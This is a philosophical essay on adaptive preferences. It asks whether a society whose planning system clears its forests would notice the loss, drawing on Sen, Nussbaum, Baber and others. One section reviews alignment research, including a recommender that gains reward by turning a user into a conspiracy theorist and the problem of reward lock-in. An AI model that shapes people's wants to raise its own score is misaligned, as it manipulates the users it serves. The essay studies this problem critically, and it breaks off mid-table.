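
Endorsement is therefore weak evidence that a list is complete. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that residents would approve a complete list at 95% of reviews and an incomplete one at 90%. If they approve, a reviewer should multiply her odds that the list is complete by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If they object, she should double her odds that something is missing, because objections are twice as common under an incomplete list. So a society can reasonably take complaints seriously without treating their absence as much evidence that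 the list is complete.

Nussbaum has a good but partial answer. Her list rests on what a decent human life requires, so someone could argue on those grounds for listing wild nature even if no resident wanted it. But then that argument, rather than the test for adaptation, would show that nature was missing from the list.

### Having an AI system learn what people want

Adaptation also causes trouble for an AI system that learns what people want and provides it, instead of working from a list. The philosopher Iason Gabriel discusses adaptation in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), where alignment means the problem of making AI systems act on the right aims. The paper compares six things that a system could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values.

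Revealed preferences are those a system can infer from people's behavior. Gabriel repeats Sen's objection that such preferences may be adaptive, and adds that a system serving them could act on compromised data that reflects entrenched discrimination. He also notes that behavior only gives information about choices people actually face. In the forest society, nobody chooses between an afternoon in the woods and one at the theatre, so a system could watch the residents for years and learn nothing about how much they would value a forest.

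Informed preferences are what people would want if they were rational and knew the relevant facts. But correcting people's beliefs may not restore a desire they have lost. Gabriel makes a similar criticism, based on Hume's view that a person could have any aim at all while being fully informed and reasoning well.

An objective account of people's interests looks more promising, since it doesn't depend on what they want. Gabriel mentions health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. This list is only a set of examples, but it leaves out wild nature. He points out that an account based on interests might overlook the intrinsic value of the environment, meaning its value apart from any benefit to people. He also says that measures based on capabilities have won some agreement across cultures. This is better evidence than agreement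 within one society, because different cultures usually lack different things. But it would be much weaker evidence if one AI system had reshaped all of them according to the same list.

Gabriel ultimately favors values, meaning principles about what is good or right. He observes that a system can't consult values directly, so in practice it would follow people's beliefs about them. That would protect forests only as long as the residents kept believing that forests were good.

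*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes preference changes due to learning and reflection from those due to drift or to adapting to an oppressive or addictive environment. When people learn, a system can aim at what they would want if they knew more. When they adapt, their new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, so more information doesn't tell the system which to follow. Following their current preferences risks pushing people somewhere undesirable. A system could combine a person's past, present and future preferences, but it is unclear who should decide how much weight each gets.

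The paper proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, rather than target preferences, and that everyone with a stake in those standards negotiate them. This could help the forest society if people agreed, before the clearing began, that a land-management system must preserve what it can't replace. A later negotiation would be less reliable, because the negotiators might already have adapted to the loss.

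### Adaptation and the incentive to influence

A list optimizer's score doesn't depend on what the residents want, but an AI system that aims to satisfy people can score higher by changing their wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem formally. In a Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent acting over time, each action moves the world to a new state with some probability, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change with *θ*, the person's state of mind, and each action can alter both the world and *θ*.

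In their main example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the idea at first and scores the first one at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, converting him gives a higher total than leaving him alone as soon as it plans three or more steps ahead. Bob ends up satisfied, although the original Bob would have been appalled.

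Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences a person when the person's wants develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every best way of pursuing it influences the person. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these definitions are broad when comparing them with earlier ones. By this standard, even the list optimizer has an incentive to influence the residents, because if it had done nothing, the forest would still be standing and more residents would want it.

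But the residents' loss of interest doesn't raise the list optimizer's score, whereas the recommender's gains come from converting Bob. If people's wants never changed, the recommender would have no reason to send conspiracy theories to Bob, who would always hate them. The list optimizer would still clear the forest, and the residents would stay unhappy about it.

The difference affects which safeguards work. Designers can remove the recommender's incentive by making sure it gains nothing from changing Bob. The list optimizer already gains nothing from changing the residents, so the same safeguard would not protect the forest.

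*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a test of whether a system satisfies the preferences people express can't, on its own, distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that wins their compliance by shaping what they want. A system that clears the forest and lets people get used to its absence could pass that test.

### Whose wants should judge the clearing?

If people's wants change, someone has to decide which wants to judge the outcome by. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. A forest version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how much the choice matters. Residents who are attached to the forest value a year with it at 10 and a year with theatres in its place at 0. Those who have adapted value a year with the theatres at 12 and a year with the forest at 8. The system can keep the forest for ten years or clear it at the start. If it clears the forest,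 the attached residents adapt after one year.

| Objective | Wants that judge the outcome | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those people have in each year | Clears the forest (108 against 100) |
| Final reward | Those people have at the end | Clears it (120 against 100) |
| Initial reward | Those people have at the start | Keeps it (100 against 0) |
| Natural shifts | Those people would have had if the system had done nothing | Keeps it (100 against 0) |
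| Constrained real-time | Those people have in each year, but the system may not alter them | Keeps it |
| Myopic reward | Those people have now, looking one year ahead | Keeps it (10 against 0) |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every set, and none may find the result worse than inaction | Keeps it |

Most of the objectives protect the forest because the residents started out attached to it. Suppose instead that the society has never had a forest, its people have the wants of those who adapted, and the designer is deciding whether to plant one. If all the numbers stay the same and a year with a forest makes people attached to it, none of the seven objectives that use the residents' own wants recommends planting. The privileged objective recommends it only if the designer has already decided that the attached residents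 are right.

If attached people valued a year with a forest at 15 instead of 10, the real-time and final objectives would favor planting. The initial, natural-shifts, constrained, myopic and ParetoUD objectives would still favor not planting. They guard against the system making people worse off according to their current preferences, and they do so equally well when those preferences result from an earlier loss.

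Carroll and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own examples. Each of the eight objectives either allows influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. They also show that changing the story while keeping the numbers can change our intuitions about what the system should do, which suggests that the mathematics alone can't determine this. Designers have to choose between caution and contestable judgments about which influence is acceptable. For the forest society, someone has to judge whether forests are good for people, which is what the review was supposed to find out.

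Reviewing the list more often may not help. If a system learns Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist and then serves them, it has an incentive to keep him that way. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They note that retraining the system regularly might not solve the problem, because Bob could ask for more of the same each time. The residents could likewise ask for the same list at every review, even though their system has no incentive to keep them indifferent.

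### Noticing a decline and stopping it

The argument relies on complaints being enough to change the list. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people who noticed their influence slipping away could coordinate to stop it, mostly because they would lack the power. People might try to protect their place in the economy through government or cultural pressure, but companies that profit from replacing human workers would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. States that depended on taxing AI profits would have less reason to listen to their citizens.

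Culture could keep people wanting a good after it has gone. A resident born too late for forests might still come to want one from a novel or an old song. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to compete with people in making art. If those systems produced most stories and were built to entertain, forests might appear in stories less often as fewer people asked for forests. This extends their argument to a case they don't discuss, and forests could easily appear more often instead, since audiences often like stories about lost worlds.

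Kulveit and colleagues define a society's systems as aligned to the extent that they satisfy what people want, and explicitly say this doesn't settle whether those systems are ethical or just. By that definition, the forest society becomes better aligned as its residents lose interest in forests, so their adaptation could go unnoticed.

*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that the accounts it examines, including Kulveit and colleagues', all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The argument that people would not complain at the reviews also depends on a smooth decline. In the model with full adaptation and a loss of 1 point a year, suppose that after a few decades a housing shortage led the system to clear 10 points in a single year. The felt loss would jump from about 5 to 14, then fall to 12.2 the next year and 10.8 the year after,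 before dropping below the complaint threshold of 10. People would complain during those three years, and whether the list changed could depend on whether a review fell within them.

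## The case that people would go on missing it

If nobody mentions forests at a review, the residents may have stopped wanting them, but they may also still want them and keep quiet, or feel bad without connecting the feeling to the loss of the forests. Anyone who relies on the review to correct the list assumes that some of the desire survives and that reviewers can detect it.

### Permanent interests

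In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended individual freedom by appeal to utility, but he meant utility "grounded on the permanent interests of man as a progressive being". The phrase implies that some interests stay the same whatever a society provides. Nussbaum points out in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that Mill connected these interests with desire as well as human nature. He thought people who had tried both liberty and its absence would prefer liberty.

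Nussbaum makes a similar claim about the capabilities on her list. Elster thought a preference showed learning if it survived a return to the old circumstances, and Nussbaum thinks preferences for literacy, health, political liberty and safety from violence would survive such a return. Women who learn to read find it valuable and even delightful, and they don't want to go back. Even Jayamma, whose life had improved very little, learned to demand things from the health system and the government, apparently for good.

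Nussbaum adds that these stories would not be plausible in reverse. Suppose a woman who can read, drinks clean water and knows she may leave a violent husband loses all three, and within a few years no longer minds. This story would be as believable as the real ones if wants simply followed circumstances. If it is less believable, something in people seems to favor these goods all along, and poverty, fear or ignorance suppresses the desire for them until conditions improve.

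But a preference that lasts once people have it need not have existed beforehand. A child who learns to love chess may love it all her life, and nobody thinks she was suppressing that love before she saw a board. The case that people had been suppressing a preference would be stronger if they came to value the good quickly, in many places and without much persuasion.

People may also refuse to go back for reasons that have nothing to do with permanent interests. Nussbaum cites the legal theorist Cass Sunstein on the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to value an item more highly when they own it and might have to part with it. She also remarks that privileged people get used to pampering and may be unusually discontented when it stops. A man whose wife has always cooked for him won't want to start cooking, but this hardly shows that he has a permanent interest in having someone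 cook for him.

Nussbaum can accept this, because desire is only secondary support in her case for the list. It is a bigger problem for someone who hopes to find omitted goods by looking at what people refuse to give up, since they would find cars and servants along with liberty.

Nussbaum's choice of cases matters too. In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, Terlazzo (2014) complains that Nussbaum relies on intuitively compelling examples and never states a principle for deciding which preferences are adaptive. Someone looking for people who enjoyed a good and then lost interest in it might find plenty, such as adults who gave up the piano and don't miss it.

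### Women who return to traditional lives

Some women leave paid work for a traditional life at home, and some take up the veil again. Nussbaum replies that these women have changed what they do, but have not asked the state to remove the choice. Her example is Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up veiling and in some respects wanted to return to it. When a political lobby asked her to help make veiling compulsory, she vehemently opposed the idea. She thought the problem was men's conduct and that men should restrain themselves.

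Nussbaum says that to refute the one-way claim, a critic would have to find women who had experienced the full range of central capabilities and then chose, with full information and without intimidation, to deny those capabilities politically to all women. These conditions make the claim easier to defend but harder to test, and a critic could fairly ask whether any women would meet them. For example, Nussbaum doesn't count the women who campaigned for restrictions in Iran as evidence against her, because she thinks they are extremely unlikely to have foreseen or wanted such a repressive regime.

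She also predicts that regimes which thwart central capabilities will be unstable, and gives Iran as an example, but the Islamic Republic was already about twenty years old when she published the book. Even if she was right about the underlying discontent, a forest society could clear a great deal of land in that time.

Nussbaum's reply applies well to forests. A woman who leaves a village in the woods for a city flat and never visits the woods again has only changed how she lives. She would be a counterexample if, knowing both lives, she voted to leave no forest for anyone. Many people like her would probably vote against that, so the one-way argument gives some reason to expect strong opposition when people start clearing the forests.

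A comparison that relies on people who have lived under both conditions is much weaker evidence about their grandchildren, who may have known only one. The grandchildren might never ask for a forest, even if they might refuse to give one up once they had it.

Nussbaum's best evidence that people can recover a want after generations without it comes from Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister. Writing in a British prison, he compared British India to a country house where the British occupied the best rooms and the Indians the servants' hall. He said most Indians had accepted this as the natural order of things, yet an independence movement grew among them. But Indians could see how the British lived. In the forest society, everybody lacks the same thing, so nobody can see others enjoying it.

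Mill's own remarks about custom also give a reason to doubt that permanent interests will lead people to complain. He writes that custom is a second nature that people continually mistake for the first, so the rules of their own country seem self-evident to them. Nussbaum quotes another passage, where he says that a society without liberty leaves human capacities "withered and starved". A person can have a permanent interest in something without feeling it, and she may not feel anything in particular when a capacity is starved.

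### Private dissent

Outsiders can also mistake silence for contentment. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), the political scientist James Scott distinguishes the "public transcript", how subordinates speak and act in front of powerful people, from the "hidden transcript", what they say among themselves. A tenant may bow to his landlord in the morning and mock him to his family that evening. People also express some of the hidden transcript in public, but in disguised form, through gossip, songs and folktales. Scott therefore distrusts deference as evidence that people accept their position.

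He also argues that people who have never known another social order can still imagine one by turning their own upside down. Serfs could picture a world in which lords served them, or one with no lords at all. This is a good reply to the claim that people can't want what they have never seen, but it works less well for forests and marshes. A serf can imagine freedom by imagining life without the lord, but a resident who imagines her life without the walls, noise and neighbors pictures only an empty field. She might want that, and it would be a start, but it wouldn't give her the idea of a marsh.

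The residents also have less reason than a tenant to hide what they want, because nobody would evict them for saying they want trees. They might still keep quiet out of embarrassment, or because complaining seems pointless, so a reviewer could look for signs of the want outside the official consultation. Residents who miss forests might fill their balconies with plants, feed foxes against the rules, or take holidays in forests abroad. If they do none of these things, and don't joke or sing about forests either, it is harder to believe that they secretly want them.

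Scott allows that domination might succeed more deeply where people are isolated from each other and closely watched. An AI system that ran the whole society might watch people that closely. Reviewers could use the records of this surveillance to learn what people privately want, but people who knew this might stop talking.

### Baber's ordinary choosers

In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), the philosopher H. E. Baber argues that most of the women in the literature on adaptive preferences made ordinary choices among bad options and never adapted their preferences. Vasanti, for example, liked a home without beatings best, a home with occasional beatings second, and homelessness least. She believed, with good reason, that she could only choose between the last two. When her family took her back, contrary to custom, she left her husband. Jayamma would have taken a better job if anyone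 had offered her one. Since nobody did, she preferred doing her bad job calmly to doing it in constant outrage.

Baber's argument depends on separating preference from desire. Desire, in the sense she thinks Elster and Nussbaum have in mind, is a felt craving. A preference is a disposition to choose. Someone prefers *x* to *y* if she would choose *x* after careful thought and with all relevant information. People can have a preference without knowing it. Baber's example is a student who takes Spanish but would have chosen Sanskrit if she had ever heard of it. On this account, the fox lost only his craving for the grapes. He preferred them all along, because he would have jumped for them as soon as they came within reach.

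Baber accepts that preferences sometimes change, and gives the example of a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm. A robber held several bank employees hostage in a vault, and they became attached to him. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the Swedish prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers. Baber sees no such change in the women near Mahabubnagar, and doubts that they would ever have told a visitor that they enjoyed malnutrition.

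Baber also uses this distinction to question opinion surveys. In some countries a large share of women tell interviewers that a husband may be justified in beating his wife. She suspects that many of them are describing the local code of conduct rather than their own view of it. In Nigeria the share fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. She takes such falls as a sign that women had learned of other codes, but they could equally well have changed their minds about what was right. Still, the same ambiguity could easily arise at a review, where a resident asked what makes a life go well may simply recite the official list.

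Baber briefly discusses a case similar to the forest society. She thinks working-class Americans who campaign for jobs in coal mines and heavy industry are unlikely to prefer polluted rivers and bare hillsides to woods and streams where they could hike, fish and hunt. In her view, they just doubt that they will get any other work. Residents who vote to replace a wood with housing may be making the same kind of trade, in which case their vote would not show that they are indifferent to the wood.

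Even if Baber is right, her argument doesn't justify the usual review, which waits for people to complain. Someone can prefer a good, in her sense, without missing it. The fox who called the grapes sour, for example, would not have complained about lacking them. Reviewers who accept her account should instead ask people about specific options, such as whether they would use a free train to a forest an hour away. But this method can only detect a missing good if someone has already thought to ask about it.

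It is also hard to tell with her test whether an offer revealed a want or created it. If residents see a forest and love it, Baber can say that they preferred it all along, but an advertiser could say the same about any product that sells.

### Khader's selective adaptation

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, the philosopher Serene Khader argues in a 2011 book that people with adaptive preferences fail to desire some things that are good for them but still want many others. She rejects the idea, which Sen's picture of a person who has learned to take pleasure in very little can suggest, that deprivation wears away someone's whole sense of what she deserves. People with adaptive preferences sometimes resist the arrangements that harm them, and Khader wants outsiders who hope to help to look for this resistance and build on it, partly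 by discussing with people what a better life would be.

Khader also describes mistakes that lead outsiders to see adaptation where there is none. They may mistake a choice among bad options for a settled preference, as Baber thinks Nussbaum did. They may not notice that someone is giving up one good to protect others, like a woman who risks HIV infection because refusing her husband could mean losing his income and her physical safety. Or they may confuse an unfamiliar way of living well with deprivation. A visitor to the forest society could make this mistake if the residents had developed a rich life around gardens and tame animals that gave them everything a forest would.

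The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees that selectivity is important but doubts that earlier writers had missed it. The reviewer also asks why we should call a preference adaptive if the person has simply made a rational choice under bad conditions. A further difficulty is that Khader's definition counts a preference as adaptive only if we believe that people might be persuaded to change it after scrutinizing it and experiencing better conditions. The definition therefore excludes any indifference that we think nothing could reverse, so we can't use it to learn how often people are beyond persuasion.

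Selective adaptation leaves people whose wants have failed in one area able to speak up about others. But it may not help them notice what an incomplete list leaves out. The residents could be assertive about their health, their safety and the quality of the plays, and indifferent only to forests. Their other complaints would even make the review seem to be working well.

### Trouble in the listed goods

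Even if people stopped wanting forests completely, the loss could still be noticed, because goods affect each other. Mill thought liberty was good partly because it lets people satisfy more of their other interests, so a society that left liberty off its list might find people frustrated in their work and marriages. In the society without forests, residents might become lonely because they no longer meet on walks, or bored because every entertainment is a performance. Company and entertainment are both on the list, so the system would detect these problems even if nobody mentioned forests.

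Such a connection can protect the forest directly, because the theorem about omitted attributes covers only goods that compete with each other. If forests make people calmer and healthier, some forest may raise the listed score. But fairly good substitutes can remove nearly all of this protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a share *f* of the land is forest and the score is 100(1 − *f*) + *c*√*f*. The first term is what the built-up land supplies, and *c* measures how much the forest contributes to comfort. The score is highest when *f* is (*c*/200)². With *c* at 100, the system keeps a quarter of the land as forest. If soundproof flats and films then replace four fifths of the forest's contribution, *c* falls to 20 and the system keeps only 1% of the land as forest.

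Finding the cause of the trouble is harder than noticing it. Suppose 10 in every 100 residents report feeling restless. The system clears the northern district in year one, and the rate there rises to 16 while the southern rate stays at 10. In year eleven it clears the south, and the rate there rises to 16 too. A planner would have good reason to suspect the clearing. If the system instead took a little land from both districts every year, both rates would rise gradually together, while work, housing and diet were also changing and might equally be responsible.

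Even a planner who identifies the cause may treat only the symptom. If evening classes bring the rate back down to 10 and cost less than replanting, the system will offer evening classes, since the list only requires it to reduce restlessness. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (2009), which discusses young people who rejected higher education, distinguishes adapting the means of achieving well-being from adapting its ends. A resident who finds calm in an evening class instead of a wood has changed her means but kept her end. She has lost nothing if forests were only a means to calm, but if contact with wild nature is good in itself, as the example assumes, she has lost something good and her calm hides the loss.

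The argument from connected goods is strongest where substitutes fail. If restlessness stayed at 14 whatever the planner tried, and fell only among residents who had spent time in the woods, the planner would have to include forests in its plans. But it would include them only as a treatment for restlessness, and would drop them as soon as somebody found a cheaper one.

### Biology and tradition

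People seem more likely to go on missing goods rooted in human biology than goods that depend on a tradition. If a society left out food or sleep, its residents would complain within days, and nobody would need to teach them what hunger was. But people learn from others to want a particular kind of song or a religious rite. If the last singers die without pupils, people may still want music without missing the kind those singers sang.

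However, a biological need doesn't always come with a feeling that identifies it. The urge to breathe comes mainly from a build-up of carbon dioxide, not a lack of oxygen, so someone breathing pure nitrogen can lose consciousness with little warning. The women near Mahabubnagar didn't recognize even their own malnutrition. Bodily feelings can keep a good from being left off a list only if lacking it feels bad and people can work out from the feeling what they lack.

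Traditions can also keep people wanting something they have lost. A religious community may mourn a ruined temple for centuries because it teaches its children to mourn it. People rarely have to be taught to notice a need like hunger, but when the body signals the lack of a good only weakly, a tradition could do more than that signal to keep people missing it.

Wanting contact with wild nature may depend on both. If people inherit a liking for trees and water, residents who had never seen a forest might still crowd around the ponds and pay more for a flat overlooking one. The planner could satisfy that liking with more ponds. But to want an unmanaged marsh full of wild animals, residents would probably need stories, naturalists, or a grandparent who remembers one.

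## The case that a good nobody misses is no loss

Suppose that a century after the clearing, no resident wants a forest or would want one after thinking it over. The reviewers hear nothing about forests and leave the list unchanged. Some philosophers would say the reviewers are right, because the residents have the lives they want and so the absence of forests does them no harm.

Anyone who takes this view has to reject the forest example's assumption that contact with wild nature is good for people whether or not they want it. On this view, forests were good for the residents who wanted them and stopped being good for anyone once the last of those residents died. So the list was incomplete for some decades and then became complete without anyone adding to it.

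The condition about thinking it over is meant to exclude cases of ignorance. A sick man who has never heard of a medicine doesn't want it, but he would if someone explained what it does, so going without it is a loss to him.

### Bruckner's endorsement test

The philosopher Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences in 2009. Elster had asked how a person came to have a preference, but Bruckner asks whether she would stand by it now. According to Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), Bruckner considers an adaptive preference rational if the person would approve of it after thinking it over, even if she hasn't yet examined it.

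Breakey gives an example of a preference with a bad origin that still deserves respect. Amy's parents hoped to get rich from her talent for tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. Now that she is an adult and free of them, she loves the game, and being stopped from playing would be a real loss to her. In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) similarly argues that Colburn fails to show that anything is wrong with preferences formed covertly.

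Not every resident would pass the test. A retired forester who says that forests were never worth much might realize, on reflection, that he began saying so only after the clearing, and change his mind. His granddaughter, who has never seen a forest, would pass, because she examines her lack of interest, finds nothing suspicious about it and remains uninterested.

Whether she passes depends on how much she has to know. If she can reflect using only what she already knows, the test is too easy, and the orphan who stays a monk because he can't picture any other life would pass it too. If she must first know what living near a forest is like, she might change her mind, but she can't learn that at home. Requiring her to know about every life she could have led would be absurd. Some amount of information in between may be reasonable, but a reviewer who thinks forests matter and one who doesn't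 will probably disagree about whether it includes a month in the woods.

Her standards may have adapted as well. If she judges forests by whether they are safe, comfortable and entertaining, she is using the same list that omits forests.

### The Stoic and Epicurean case

Ancient Stoic and Epicurean philosophers thought that happiness depends closely on having wants that life can satisfy. Breakey calls it "Hellenistic adaptation" when someone loses a desire because it makes her less happy and she either has little chance of satisfying it or would have to give up a great deal to do so.

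He gives four ways such desires make people unhappy, and all could affect a resident who still longs for forests. She is disappointed whenever she looks for one. If a few woods remain, she worries about losing them. The longing is unpleasant in itself, as Epicurus thought some wants are. It also competes with her other wants, because she spends weekends looking for trees instead of seeing her friends. The Stoic Epictetus says that whoever can give or withhold what you want is your master, so a resident who stops wanting forests also gains some independence from the planners.

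Breakey doesn't defend the fox, who could sensibly have stopped longing for the grapes without deciding they were sour. He also distinguishes adaptation from resignation, in which a person still wants something but has learned that nothing she does will get it, or that her wants don't count. He thinks resignation describes Vasanti better than a changed preference does, because she went on hating the abuse. On his reading, most of Sen's and Nussbaum's examples involve resignation or moral beliefs that others have taught the victims. Reformers can challenge those beliefs while still respecting people's preferences.

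This defence applies better to the residents who saw the forests cleared than to their grandchildren, who never wanted forests and so had no desire to give up. It also assumes that people have no reason to expect their situation to improve. That is true of a resident acting alone, who can't save the last marsh. But if a thousand residents each sensibly stop wanting the marsh for this reason, nobody will speak up for it at the review, where together they could have saved it.

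Breakey himself limits what these preferences can justify. Suppose a woman living under illiberal conditions decides she would rather not have a career. Her preference is a good reason not to push her into one, but no reason to think her daughters shouldn't want careers, since they may live under different conditions. Breakey therefore thinks adaptive preferences should count when a person gives or withholds consent for herself, but not when a society decides what opportunities other people will have. A vote to clear the last forest is a decision about other people's opportunities, so even on this sympathetic account, the residents' indifference wouldn't justify it.

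He also suggests that the limits of adaptation may show what people need. If people never get used to having no control over their lives, for instance, that may be a sign that some control is a basic human interest. But getting used to lacking something doesn't show that people don't need it. The women near Mahabubnagar needed food, even though they seem to have got used to malnutrition.

### Dorsey's red herring

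The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks it is a mistake to treat adaptive preferences as a reason to revise theories of morality, justice or the personal good that give weight to what people prefer, as philosophers often do. As the title *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) suggests, he thinks the focus on adaptation distracts from whatever explains what is wrong in these cases.

Suppose two women each earn half of what men earn for the same work, and neither minds. One tried for years to get a raise before she stopped caring, while the other has never been much interested in money. If the pay is unjust, it seems equally unjust in both cases, so the first woman's adaptation can't be what makes it unjust. Adaptation can also happen without anything being wrong, as when a child stops wanting to fly.

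The same goes for forests. Suppose one resident has adapted to living without them, and a newcomer from a wooded country never cared for them. If contact with wild nature is good for people whether or not they want it, both lack something good; otherwise, neither does. Establishing which of them had adapted therefore wouldn't tell a reviewer whether forests belong on the list.

Adaptation could still matter as evidence, because it gives the reviewer a reason not to treat the residents' indifference as a sign that forests are worthless. Dorsey could accept this, since the point is about how we discover a loss, not what makes something a loss.

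### Barnes on disability

Disabled people report welfare about as high as other people's, and sometimes higher. Begon notes in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that this surprises many non-disabled people, who think of disability as one of the worst things that could happen to them. They can keep this belief by saying that disabled people have adapted to their misfortune. Barnes (2009) objects in *Disability and adaptive preference* that calling a preference adaptive can be a way to dismiss what people say about their own lives.

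The dismissal also risks being circular. On Nussbaum's account, we can't tell a harmful adaptation from a harmless one without first deciding which things are central to a good life. A critic who uses that account to set aside a deaf woman's testimony has therefore already decided that deafness makes her life worse, which is what she denies. The critic's own preference for hearing also developed in the only life he has known, but he is unlikely to call it adaptive. Barnes writes in later work, quoted by Begon, that the idea of adaptive preferences, when misapplied, "can simply entrench pre-existing biases".

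A visitor from a wooded country could easily make this mistake about the residents. She finds them cheerful, can't believe anyone would be cheerful without trees, and concludes they have adapted, but they know far more than she does about what their lives are like.

The comparison with disability is imperfect, though. Many disabled people refuse cures, so a lack of alternatives can't explain why they prefer their lives, but nobody has offered the residents a forest. Disabled people also live among non-disabled people and constantly hear about what they are supposed to be missing, whereas the residents may never hear forests mentioned.

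Begon wants to keep the idea of adaptive preferences, because otherwise a society could ignore mistreatment on the grounds that nobody complains. She asks what we are using a preference as evidence of. A person may be a reliable guide to her own well-being but an unreliable guide to what a just society owes her, or the reverse. Begon's example is a woman who chooses genital cutting because she can't marry without it and would be poor and low in status if she stayed single. Her choice may be perfectly rational, but it is no evidence of what a just society would offer her. When we say this, we criticize her options rather than her reasoning. Similarly, a reviewer could believe a resident who says her life is going well and still doubt that her indifference should settle what the society provides for everyone.

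### Goods that matter whether or not one minds

Sen and Nussbaum reply to the view that a good nobody misses is no loss by arguing that some things have intrinsic worth, so failing to be nourished matters whether or not one minds. Terlazzo finds the idea in Nussbaum's early work, where the capabilities on her list are ends in themselves and help to make a life recognizably human. If that is right, people should want to be nourished because it is good, and it remains good even if they no longer want it.

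Nourishment may be too easy an example, however. A malnourished woman who doesn't mind being malnourished probably does mind being tired, falling ill and losing children, so someone who thinks that only wants matter can still explain why her condition is bad. A better test of the reply would be a case where going without a good affects nothing else the person wants or feels. Forests might be such a case, if substitutes have taken over everything they did for people's health and mood. But a healthy, contented resident who lacks a marsh is much less obviously badly off than a malnourished woman who lacks food. The intrinsic-worth reply is therefore most persuasive where frustrated wants already explain the harm, and less persuasive about goods that people really could stop missing.

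Terlazzo raises a different objection, about respect. She accepts that Nussbaum respects people's ability to live by their own convictions, since nobody has to use the opportunities on the list. But she argues that if Nussbaum defines harmful adaptation as failing to value what is on the list, Nussbaum also refuses to recognize the value of any preference that conflicts with it. A resident who had thought hard about her life in the city and still did not value something on the list would learn that the reviewers took her conclusion as a sign of harmful adaptation.

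She might reasonably resent that. But the reviewers could disagree with her respectfully by telling her why they think she is missing something and listening to her answer. It seems disrespectful if they stop listening because they have already classified what she says as adaptation.

### The preference adjustment machine

If all that matters is satisfying preferences, we can do good by changing the world to fit people's preferences or by changing the preferences instead. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, thinks changing the preferences is sometimes right. If a teenager longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice, her parents should probably encourage her to take up painting or sports. If a couple can afford only one honeymoon and want to go to different places, it would help if one of them came to prefer the other's choice.

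But Zinke also imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will passionately want it to be even. Once everyone is connected, the existing population's preferences are as satisfied as they can be, whatever the world is like. The result would still be ideal even if the system had cleared the forests or let people go hungry.

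Many people strongly want nobody to interfere with their preferences, but Zinke argues that this would not rule the machine out, because it could change that preference first. Bruckner's test would not help much either if the machine also adjusted the standards people use when they reflect, since they would examine their new preferences and heartily approve of them.

Someone who thinks the residents have lost nothing can reply that she isn't recommending such a machine. She can say that the residents aren't badly off now without saying that anyone should have changed their wants, just as we can say that a widower has recovered from his grief without approving of his wife's death.

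This is a fair reply, but a utilitarian who judges actions only by how much preference satisfaction they produce can't use it. Zinke considers giving such a utilitarian an extra rule: satisfy people's existing preferences first, and change them only if that is impossible. The rule gives sensible answers, but she doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify it. If only the amount of satisfaction matters, there is no reason to favor existing preferences. The natural reason for putting them first is that people should shape their own wants, which treats autonomy as valuable in itself. She fears that most variants of the rule have the same problem, and mentions one that uses Bruckner's idea of reflective endorsement.

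If the utilitarian accepts that autonomy is good for people in itself, she accepts that at least one thing is good for them whether or not they want it. It is then harder for her to deny that other things, such as contact with wild nature, could be too.

### What desire, hedonist and objective-list theories imply

Whether the residents have lost anything depends largely on what makes a life go well.

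Desire theories are the most favorable to the view that a good nobody misses is no loss, but even these theories disagree with each other. Suppose a resident has ten equally strong wants, all satisfied. If she had grown up near a forest, she would also have wanted forests, and all eleven wants would have been satisfied. If only frustrated wants make a life worse, she has lost nothing, because she has no frustrated wants in either life. If we add up satisfied wants, the forest life is better by one, although she doesn't miss forests. This second method also has the awkward consequence of counting Parfit's drug as a benefit, since the drug gives people an extra want every morning and then satisfies it. A third version counts only the wants she would have if she were well informed, so whether she has lost anything depends on what she would want if she knew what forests were like.

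For hedonists, losing the forests matters only if the residents would have enjoyed their lives more with them. Whether the residents want forests makes no difference in itself. Suppose that residents average 7 out of 10 for enjoyment and would have averaged 7.5 if the forests had survived. They have lost half a point, but nobody notices because nobody there has ever had it. A hedonist reviewer would need an outside comparison, such as a similar country that still has forests, to detect the loss. If films and gardens provided just as much enjoyment as the forests would have, she should conclude that the residents have lost nothing.

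On objective list theories, even fully contented residents have lost something if contact with wild nature belongs on the list of what is good for people. But these theories don't by themselves establish that it belongs there. An objective list theorist who thinks forests are good only for calming people down would agree with the hedonist about the films.

| Theory | Residents don't want forests but would have enjoyed life more with them | Residents don't want forests and would have enjoyed life no more with them |
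|---|---|---|
| Desire theory, counting frustrated wants | No loss | No loss |
| Desire theory, adding up satisfied wants | Loss, if they would have had more satisfied wants | Loss, if they would have had more satisfied wants |
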